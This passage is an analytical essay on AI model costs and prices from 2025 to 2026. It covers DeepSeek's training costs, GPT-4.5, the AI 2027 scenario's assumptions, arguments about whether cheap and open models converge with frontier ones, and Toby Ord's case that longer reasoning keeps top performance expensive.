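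He thought R1 was cheaper because DeepSeek sold it at close to the cost of serving it while OpenAI added a large markup, not because R1 was 30 times more efficient to run. Another newsletter, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, treats o1 as much more expensive to run and infers that it is probably the larger model. OpenAI hasn't published o1's size, so outsiders can't tell which explanation matters more. The difference is important for a forecast because a competitor can remove a markup almost overnight, while a high computing cost falls only as chips and methods improve.

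### What the six million dollars paid for

R1 is DeepSeek-V3, a model the company had released in December 2024, with additional training in reasoning. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

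DeepSeek reported that training took 3.7 days per trillion tokens. The whole run used about 2.7 million chip-hours, which cost $5.3 million at $2 each.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Epoch AI estimated the cost from details in DeepSeek's papers. About 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 problems, 64 answers per problem and 4,000 tokens per answer, come to 2 trillion tokens. That would take about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a fifth of what V3 had needed, and cost around $1 million. Epoch AI guessed the number of problems per step from earlier work, and the true number could have been half as large. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000.

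Epoch AI has no comparable figure for o1, but its list of the largest known training runs includes o1 as a model that probably took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because OpenAI likely built it on something at least as good as GPT-4o. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 12 times as many as V3. It inferred this from GPT-4o's benchmark scores, and when it tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, the estimate was 4.6 times the true value. The method can easily overestimate the compute used for an efficiently trained model, and GPT-4o may have been one.

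About a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by around 17% in a day. Investors had reason to wonder whether AI companies would keep buying so many chips if a good model cost only $6 million to train. But several popular accounts of what had happened were wrong.

One claim, that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, compared a single training run with a company's whole budget. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Most of its computing that year went to experiments, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). DeepSeek also had to pay for experiments and staff. Unconfirmed reports said it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion,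 and V3's training run used about 4% of that number.

Epoch AI found DeepSeek's reported figures for the run plausible and, if anything, high for a model of this design, so sceptics were wrong to accuse the company of hiding the true cost. The chips reached only about 23% of their theoretical speed, largely because a mixture-of-experts model has to move a lot of data between chips.

Others suspected that R1 owed its abilities to the outputs of American models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied its success depended on them. By then people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

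### Was DeepSeek on trend?

The best-known reply came from Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and considered it the more important innovation of the two, since R1 mostly repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He calculated as follows:

1. The cost of training a model of fixed quality falls by about 4 times a year.
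2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should by now cost 3 to 4 times less.
3. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by an amount worth about a factor of 2 in training cost.
4. A cost about 8 times lower would therefore be normal.

Amodei wrote that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about three to eight times as much as V3, at $6 million, which supports his argument. But he led a competitor and campaigned for limits on chip exports to China, so he had an interest in the answer, and the first and third steps of the argument are his own guesses. Epoch's end-of-year review uses a decline of 3 times a year, which would make the expected saving closer to 5 times than 8, still within the range implied by his figures for Sonnet.

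The compute estimates support him less, but they are too imprecise to refute him. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 12 times V3's total. A typical error in that estimate would lower the ratio to about 5 or raise it to about 26.

The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is much firmer because Meta published its training details. Llama took 30.8 million chip-hours, while V3 took 2.8 million and was apparently the stronger model, according to a comparison that Willison quotes. If costs fell 4 times a year, they should have fallen by a factor of less than 2 in the five months between the releases, but the chip-hours fell by a factor of 11. V3 was therefore far ahead of the trend among models whose training costs could be checked. Amodei may still be right that Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar gains in private. If so, much of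 the surprise came from how little those companies disclose.

He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark at an API price about 10 times lower, but that is true only of the input price, which fell from $30 to $3. The output price fell by a factor of 4, from $60 to $15. With Epoch's weighting, the overall price fell about 6-fold in 15 months, or a little over 4-fold a year, which happens to match his estimate for training.

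Whether V3 was on trend matters less to buyers than to chip investors. Amodei agreed that the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling fast. He argued that companies spend the savings on better models, so spending on the top training runs would keep rising into the billions. This is the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues described. Amodei also expected R1 to be close to o1 only temporarily. Reasoning training was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and he thought few companies could keep up once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions.

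### GPT-4.5

On 27 February 2025, five weeks after R1, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. The average price by Epoch's weighting is $93.75 per million tokens, two and a half times GPT-4's launch price.

GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. That works out to between 86 million and 396 million chip-hours, or roughly 30 to 150 times what DeepSeek-V3 took. At $2 an hour, the run would have cost between $170 million and $800 million.

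GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. OpenAI had improved it mainly by scaling up pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe this kind of scaling. In OpenAI's launch results, GPT-4.5 clearly beat GPT-4o, for example by 71.4% to 53.6% on GPQA Diamond. But it lost to o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier. The figures below are the developers' own, with o3-mini at its high effort setting.

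| | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.4% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 38.0% | 61.0% | 49.2% |
| Input price | $75 | $1.10 | $0.55 |
| Output price | $150 | $4.40 | $2.19 |

Reasoning models use more tokens, so the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in price per token. Still, o3-mini would have to generate 34 times as many tokens as GPT-4.5 for its output to cost the same, and R1 would have to generate 68 times as many.

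GPT-4.5 did better on tasks where long reasoning helps less. It scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 15% for o3-mini, and it led by four points on a multilingual general-knowledge test. A buyer who wanted answers to obscure factual questions could reasonably have considered it the best model on sale, but it cost far more than o3-mini and did worse in mathematics, science and programming.

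Few developers could justify the price. In April 2025, OpenAI announced it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July and offered GPT-4.1 as the replacement, at $2 for input and $8 for output. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, well above GPT-4.5, and its output price was about a twentieth of GPT-4.5's.

GPT-4.5 was consistent with the scaling laws, since a larger pretraining run did produce a better model of the same kind. But Epoch AI explains that OpenAI then put more effort into post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, because additional spending brought better returns there. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Forecasters who had assumed that the best model would come from the largest pretraining run were wrong for most of 2025.

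### The three claims in early 2025

Evidence from this period counts against claim (b), that a given capability stays expensive. The price of matching GPT-4's scores fell on every benchmark Epoch examined, even if the true rate was closer to 10 times a year than to 50. The price of reasoning fell too. Four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, R1 offered roughly o1-level output at a price 27 times lower. But almost all of this evidence comes from exam-style questions and short programs with answers that are easy to check. Amodei maintained that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better than V3 at real-world coding, and the price of a given level of performance on such work might have fallen more slowly.

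GPT-4.5 is a clear counterexample to the literal form of claim (a), that the best model is also the most expensive. Even the looser form, that the top model costs more than most alternatives, was doubtful for some tasks. In early February 2025, o3-mini was the best model on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, according to Epoch AI, and its tokens cost less than half as much as GPT-4o's. The looser claim is more plausible when cost is measured per task. Artificial Analysis spent $345 testing o3-mini at high effort, which was less than the $2,767 it spent on o1 but three times what it spent on GPT-4o.

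Both o1 and o3-mini stayed slightly ahead of R1, so R1 did not refute claim (c), that the top model is always proprietary. But it brought open models much closer to the proprietary ones. Phi-4, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's tests before R1, trailed o1 by 29 percentage points on those mathematics problems, while R1 trailed o3-mini by 2.

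## From 2025: what forecasters assumed about cheap and open models

Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, don't seem to have published a widely cited median forecast for model prices or for the gap between open and closed models. Forecasters' assumptions are easier to find in longer forecasts, which depended on some price or gap, though their writers didn't always defend it.

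### What the best models cost in *AI 2027*

One of the most detailed forecasts is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, though their median dates were later. The story's leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors.

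In the story, the best performance from an AI agent in mid-2025 costs hundreds of dollars a month, because "you get what you pay for". This has held up fairly well for one person's use. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 per task in June 2026, so $300 would buy about 170 tasks a month, or eight per working day. A company running a thousand tasks a day would spend $300 in about four hours.

In the story, cheaper versions follow within months. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026 and Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper, in late 2026. In July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-3 and less capable, but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. To make strong models cheap, OpenBrain lets a model think for much longer than usual, keeps the best results, and trains a new model to produce them with less computing.

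Price gaps have turned out larger than tenfold. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 40 to 50 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small model. The comparison is rough because Luna comes from an earlier generation and isn't a reduced version of Astra.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimates what OpenBrain needs to run its best models for its own research. He allocates 6% of the company's computing to this and assumes that OpenBrain designs its own chips for the purpose.

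| Quarter of 2027 | Parameters | Copies running | Tokens per second, per copy | Company's total compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | $20 billion |
| Second | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | $25 billion |
| Third | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | $30 billion |
| Fourth | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | $45 billion |

In the first quarter, 6% of the spending is $1.2 billion, or $4,000 per copy. That is about $16,000 a year for a programmer better than any human, and a little over $2 per million tokens. By the fourth quarter, the cost falls to about $1.30 per million tokens, even though the model is far more capable. Dean expects distillation and better algorithms to shrink the best model to a fifth of its size within the year. These costs depend on his split of the company's computing, which he calls a best guess.

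The best model in *AI 2027* is therefore cheap to run, but most people can't use it because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research instead of selling them. The share of the company's computing that serves customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027. The scenario's main milestone, the "superhuman coder", must also be cheap by definition: it has to match the best programmers at a cost low enough for its owner to run many copies.

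In the forecast, the money goes into training. Training Agent-2 takes 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, a thousand times as many as GPT-4, and OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026. The spending forecast has been fairly accurate so far. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That implies it spent about $17 billion in 2025, compared with Dean's forecast of $16 billion.

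### The missing open models

A few weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models ... Don't Include Open Source AI* (2025) objected that such scenarios left out open models. It pointed to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, which anyone could already download, and to companies committed to releasing more. Its complaint that *AI 2027* never mentions open models is slightly exaggerated. In the scenario's early 2026, several public models match or exceed OpenBrain's Agent-0, "including an open-weights model", but open models play no real part in the story after that.

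The supplement gives one reason open models might fade. Dean expects Meta's share of the world's AI computing to fall from 12% to 9% because its mostly open models bring in too little revenue to justify building as fast as its rivals. In the story, China also merges its best AI researchers into a state-led project, which would have little reason to publish its weights. Meta and Chinese companies were the main suppliers of strong open models in early 2025, so these two assumptions remove most of the supply. But DeepSeek had just come close to OpenAI's best model with far less money, which should have made anyone cautious about predicting a developer's results from its revenue.

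The post also quotes *Situational Awareness*, an earlier forecast in which Leopold Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall much further behind because the leading companies made most of the important discoveries and had stopped publishing them. The post's author replies that the gap seemed to be closing, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that it was about one year.

If open models stay a year behind closed ones, anyone will be able to use in 2028 the abilities that closed models have in 2027. The post's author argues that three things follow. First, nobody can withdraw an open model or enforce limits on its use. Second, its users include governments and groups that could never train one themselves. Third, if the leading companies slow down for safety, as they do in one of the scenario's two endings, the world spends longer exposed to open models before better defences arrive. In *AI 2027*,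 a model from early 2028 can plan the release of an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, anyone could download a model with that ability in early 2029.

Kokotajlo, who appears to have written the replies for the scenario's side, answered that open models wouldn't be able to build a dangerous virus on their own before 2028, and that few groups wanted to build one. He said he would worry much more if someone showed him ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise. He thought a minor developer might release an equivalent of OpenBrain's February 2027 model in 2028, but that by then the leading developers' superintelligent systems would be watching for such attacks and could contain most of the damage. He stressed that he wasn't confident, and explained the omission partly by saying "We had very limited space."

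This reply depends on AI research speeding up as much as it does in the scenario. By June 2027 in the story, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month, so a model one year behind is missing a decade of ordinary progress. At a normal pace it would be missing only one year. The reply also requires defenders to have widely deployed their better systems by the time the open model appears. An open model far behind the leader can still be dangerous, because the number of people it could help to kill depends on its own capabilities. In July 2025 the scenario's authors moved their median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder back by a year and a half. This revision strengthens the objection, because a later takeoff gives open models more time to become dangerous before it happens.

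One commenter said the post's argument also relied too much on the cost of training. As long as progress required ever larger training runs, governments could in principle find and stop them. Then DeepScaleR, a small open model, became competitive with frontier models in high school mathematics after a $4,500 training run, though it was very bad at everything else. If the next important advance is as easy to copy, high costs won't keep it in a few companies. But the example covers only a narrow skill, and the project started from a model that someone else had paid to train.

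A published model may still be too big for most people to run. In *Most Questionable Details in AI 2027*, an online discussion of the scenario, one participant says the scenario's models couldn't run on personal computers, although OpenBrain could run about a million copies at once. By Dean's figures, a model with 10 trillion parameters needs 5 terabytes of memory even in a compressed format, about 30 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs. A terrorist group would have to rent a server to run it, and the hosting company could notice.

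### The case for convergence

*AI 2027* has the leader pulling away. In July 2025, three researchers at MIT argued that cheap models would approach the best ones even if the leaders kept multiplying their budgets. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, call a model "meek" if someone trains or runs it on a small, fixed budget. They use a scaling law of the Chinchilla type, where *C* is training compute:

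loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup>

Hardware improves so that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. They assume everyone gets both gains. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has 3.92 times as much effective compute each year. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with compute *C*<sub>0</sub>, the gap in loss after *t* years is:

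gap = 1070 × [(3.92<sup>*t*</sup> *C*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−0.155</sup> − (14<sup>*t*</sup> *C*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−0.155</sup>]

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close. The leader's term shrinks faster, so the gap widens first. In the paper's example both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The formula then gives:

| Year | Leader's training budget | Loss with a fixed $1,000 | Leader's loss | Gap |
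|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $581,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $338 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

In year 10 the leader spends 338,000 times as much as the meek developer, but its advantage is less than half what it was in year 3. By year 15 the advantage is down to 0.03, and the leader's training run costs $196 billion.

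The gap is widest when:

*t* = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

The date of the peak doesn't depend on the starting budget and isn't very sensitive to the leader's spending. If spending grows 2.4 times a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues measured for training costs, the peak comes after about 3.6 years and the largest gap is 0.15 instead of 0.20. The exponent matters much more. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020, the peak comes after about ten years.

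Gundlach and colleagues predict much faster convergence for people who rent a model instead of training one, as most do. They assume that the size of model a buyer can run at a given price per token grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest price decline in Epoch AI's 2025 study. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a ninefold gain in size is equivalent to 81 times as much compute. Better training algorithms raise that to about 227 times, compared with 14 times for the leader. At this rate, the buyer can soon run the best model, and no better one is available.

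Benchmark contamination may have inflated the ninefold figure, but in this model the cheap buyer still gains on the leader as long as the affordable size grows by more than about 2.2 times a year. A more serious problem is that the budget is per token, so it leaves out the cost of long reasoning.

Using Artificial Analysis data, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had shrunk considerably. But when they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training cost, the result was inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even slightly wider.

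### Which gaps close

Scores on MMLU-Pro can't exceed 100%, so the leading models' gains were bound to shrink as they approached that limit. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that ten times more compute now adds only one or two percentage points on this test, and that scores will level off near 95%. This could mean that extra compute makes models only slightly more capable, or only that the test has no questions left that are hard enough to show improvement.

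Gundlach and colleagues saw the problem and tried a measure that doesn't depend on a benchmark. They asked how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. At a 5% error rate, the number is roughly 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, so it grows as the models converge. With the gaps in the table above, the observer needs only about 13 tokens in year 3 and 30 in year 10. Thirty tokens is a sentence or two, so the year 10 gap of 0.09 isn't obviously negligible. People would need far more text than an ideal observer, though nobody knows how much more.

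A year later, members of the same group narrowed the claim. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap always closes on any measure with an upper limit, provided that performance never falls as compute rises. Without such a limit, the gap can stay open forever. The same two models can converge on one measure of a skill and diverge on another.

Suppose that a task consists of many steps and that a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step wrong with probability *ε*, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69 / *ε* steps. With invented error rates:

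| | Error per step, cheap model | Error per step, leader | Longest task, cheap model | Longest task, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 1% | 34 steps | 69 steps |
| Late | 0.2% | 0.03% | 346 steps | 2,310 steps |

The leader goes from handling tasks twice as long as the cheap model can handle to tasks almost seven times as long. Over the same period, the difference in error falls from 1 percentage point to 0.17, which makes the cheap model appear to be catching up. An engineer who checks the code every few hours will care less and less which model she uses, but one who wants to hand over a month of work will keep paying for the leader.

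In the loss figures above, the difference between the $1,000 model and the leader also shrinks while the ratio grows, if we leave out the 1.7 that no model can remove. The $1,000 model's remaining loss is 1.8 times the leader's in year 3 and about 7 times in year 10.

For measures without an upper limit, Fogelson and colleagues find that the gap to the leader closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, apart from some irregular cases the theorem excludes. If the measure grows like log log *C*, the gap settles at a constant, and if it grows in proportion to log *C*, the gap widens by the same amount every year. The condition for closing the gap is very demanding, because raising compute from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> operations increases log log *C* only from 3.8 to 4.5.

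In chess, the value of a better engine depends on the opponent. Engines can keep improving with more computing power, and a stronger one will keep beating a weaker one. But a cheap smartphone can already defeat the world champion, so a person who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a better engine. Many dangerous capabilities may have a similar threshold. If a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, further improvement matters less than having reached that level, and cheap models will eventually reach it too. But in a contest between attackers and defenders, the better model may keep its advantage.

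The convergence argument also depends on algorithmic progress spreading. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, cheap models improve more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap on a limited measure still closes eventually, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. But the gap can widen first, so it may close too late for a business or government planning for the next five years. Even a tiny lead can also matter a lot when only the winner is rewarded, as when a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest.

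### Revenue as a measure of progress

Leading developers can keep multiplying their compute only while someone pays for it. Fogelson and colleagues therefore call revenue a "singularly important metric" of AI capabilities. If revenue stops keeping pace with costs, the compute gap may shrink and cheap models may catch up sooner.

*AI 2027* assumes that the leading company's revenue keeps pace with its compute costs. Dean forecasts that revenue will rise from $14 billion in 2025 to $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, while annual compute costs rise from $16 billion to $40 billion and then $100 billion. (The scenario itself gives $35 billion of revenue for 2026.) He expects the revenue to come from customers who pay high prices for agents that can take over a remote worker's job. This leaves little room for cheaper competitors. If they took a third of the 2027 revenue, the company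 would have $93 billion left, which is less than its compute costs.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, went further and used revenue as an anchor for its timelines. It assumed that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

later revenue = earlier revenue × 10<sup>(points gained / 15)</sup>

One point then corresponds to about 17% more revenue. The index has been rising by roughly 15 points a year, so revenue should grow about tenfold a year if that continues. The method is appealing because revenue has no ceiling, whereas models can max out a benchmark. A few months of data can't show whether the relationship will last.

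It assumes that buyers keep paying for the best model. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on a model, and a year later the same capability costs a tenth as much. If the old capability is good enough, the company can pay $100 for the same work. Its spending would rise tenfold, to $10,000, only if it bought a hundred times as much of the old capability or moved to a better model that does something worth the higher price. New customers can make up some of the difference, but they have the same cheap options.

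Revenue could therefore stop tracking capability. If open-weight models became good enough for most office work, the leading companies might have to cut their prices, and their revenue could stall in a year when the index rose by another 15 points. Someone using the anchor would mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress and predict a later date for human-level AI. They could also overestimate progress, because a company's revenue can jump when large customers finish adopting last year's model.

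## 2025 to 2026: does longer reasoning keep top performance expensive?

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 produced better answers by writing out much more reasoning first. This reopened the question of whether top performance would stay expensive, which falling prices had seemed to settle. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but its reasoning costs grow with every question they ask.

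OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, showed how large that second bill could get. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3's results on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 per task at o3's high-compute setting, though ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, later revised its estimate upwards. Even at $3,000 per task, a company running a thousand tasks a day would spend $3 million a day. If every new record takes this much computing, the best performance will remain too expensive for most buyers, however far the price per token falls.

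### More training or more thinking

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that longer reasoning is keeping top performance expensive. He says reinforcement learning (RL) made the first reasoning models somewhat better at using a fixed number of tokens and taught them to keep reasoning usefully for about 30 times as long. Most of the improvement came from this extra length, as he had argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. RL added only about 1% to the cost of training such a model, but using the model at its best cost about 30 times as much as using the one it was built on.

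Developers could instead do more RL and keep the answers short. Ord estimated how much more they would need from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plot the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. On one chart, about 100 times more inference raises the score from roughly 20% to 80%. On the other, about 100 times more RL raises it only from 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in inference therefore adds about 30 points, and each tenfold increase in RL adds about 16. To gain the same 60 points, a developer needs roughly twice as many tenfold increases in RL, or four instead of two:

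100 times more inference ≈ 10,000 times more RL

In general, if *k* times more inference produces some improvement, getting it through RL takes about *k*<sup>2</sup> times more compute.

Later models seem to fit this rule. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. On two benchmarks, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL compute it used for GPT-5. Ord infers a tenfold increase from the token difference, so the second comparison doesn't independently test the rule.

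Scaling up RL added little to total training compute while RL was a small part of training. The table shows how total training compute changes if a developer does ten times more RL and leaves pretraining unchanged.

| RL compute before the increase, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute after it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |
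| 1,000% | 9.2 times as much |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with a chart suggesting that it had already reached 100%. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind and might get one more cheap tenfold increase.

After that, Ord expects RL to become prohibitively expensive. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, which by Ord's rule means a million times more RL compute. xAI would have to replace every chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size. That leaves letting models think for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a preprint of the same argument, Ord expects most future gains from this approach to raise the number of reasoning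 tokens, and so the cost of using the models, by orders of magnitude.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

If Ord is right, the best AI agents should be getting more expensive to run. In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, looked for signs of this in data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need for them. Ord then defines an hourly cost:

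hourly cost = cost of attempting a task as long as the time horizon / time horizon in hours

If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same, and agents are as competitive with human workers as before. If costs grow faster than horizons, the newest agents become less competitive even as they handle longer tasks.

METR's total spending on each model doesn't show whether longer reasoning keeps top performance expensive, because METR lets a model run until its performance stops improving, and sometimes well past that point. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the money spent. A human engineer costs around $120 per hour whether the task takes one hour or eight. An agent's hourly cost falls at first, then rises as extra spending brings smaller gains. At its lowest, the hourly cost is about 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet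 and about $40 for o3.

Beyond the cheapest point, the cost per hour rises steeply as tasks get longer. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. An attempt at a two-hour task cost about $240, roughly 25 times as much as an attempt at a 45-minute one, for less than three times as much work. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 per hour, or $525 per attempt, compared with $180 for an engineer doing the same task. Half of the attempts at that length fail, so each finished task cost about $1,050.

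Ord also marked the point on each curve where spending 10% more lengthens the tasks a model can do by only 1%. If the curve got no flatter after that, doubling the length would cost about a thousand times as much. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at this point and at the point where their hourly cost was lowest. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expects practical use of agents to fall further behind METR's trend.

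The evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so expensive. METR seems to have estimated their prices from o1's, so the true costs could be several times lower. All the figures close to human wages come from two of these models, o3 and GPT-5. Ord also plotted cost against time horizon and left release dates for later work. Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its lowest hourly cost was the same, which doesn't look like a steep rise over time.

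### What expensive reasoning would do to open weights

Publishing a model's parameters gives everyone its abilities if those abilities are all in the parameters, but a download is worth less if the best results also take a lot of computing on each task. A group with a free copy of a model that needs $3,000 of chip time per task avoids the developer's markup but still has to find $3,000 for every attempt. A government worried about misuse would then have more reason to watch who rents large amounts of computing, and somewhat less reason to worry about each new download.

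Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, similarly concludes that rapid growth in the inference used to serve customers would "somewhat lower the importance" of open-weight models. He says the outcome depends on where the extra inference happens. Developers can also use it internally to train models. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain does this by training new models on the best results of long reasoning. The long reasoning then becomes a one-off cost again, and anyone who can download a model trained this way benefits without paying for it.

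### How long the cost lasts

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI agreed that letting a model think longer is often more efficient than giving it more RL, and that people who want a newly possible task done may have to pay a lot for it. But it doubted that they would have to keep paying so much. Every model in Ord's analysis was among the best at its release, so his data don't cover how the price of a given time horizon changes afterwards.

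Epoch AI's main example comes from FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.2, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. One pair of models from one company can't establish a general rate. Epoch AI's broader estimate, which is very rough, is that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

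Distillation, better serving software and cheaper chips reduce the cost of each token. Developers also teach models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. In Epoch AI's hypothetical case, copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $500 two years later.

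Epoch AI also gives reasons the decline might slow. Models below some size may be unable to work well as general agents, however well developers train them. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and they do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so benchmark prices may fall faster than the price of useful work.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a more careful study, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. It measures the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks, counting both the number of tokens a model used and the price per token. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year. The Portuguese technology site Pplware gives one of the study's examples in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. Scoring about 81% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 per question with o3 and, less than 18 months later, $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna,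 roughly 725 times less.

The study also found that new capabilities get cheaper fastest. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of reaching a score falls by about 66% per quarter when a model first reaches it, and by 32% per quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would cut the cost about 75-fold and fivefold, respectively. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but didn't test, that the first developer to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. If they're right, much of what early buyers pay is markup, as Erdil thought it was with o1.

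This is strong evidence that longer reasoning doesn't keep performance expensive on the kinds of questions the study covers. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* cautions that GPQA Diamond doesn't necessarily cover the whole range of AI capabilities, and the other four benchmarks test mathematics, chess and game puzzles. None of them has an agent working for hours on software, where Ord found the high costs. The 13-fold rate also assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest model that can do the job, which few do.

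### What Ord and his critics still disagree about

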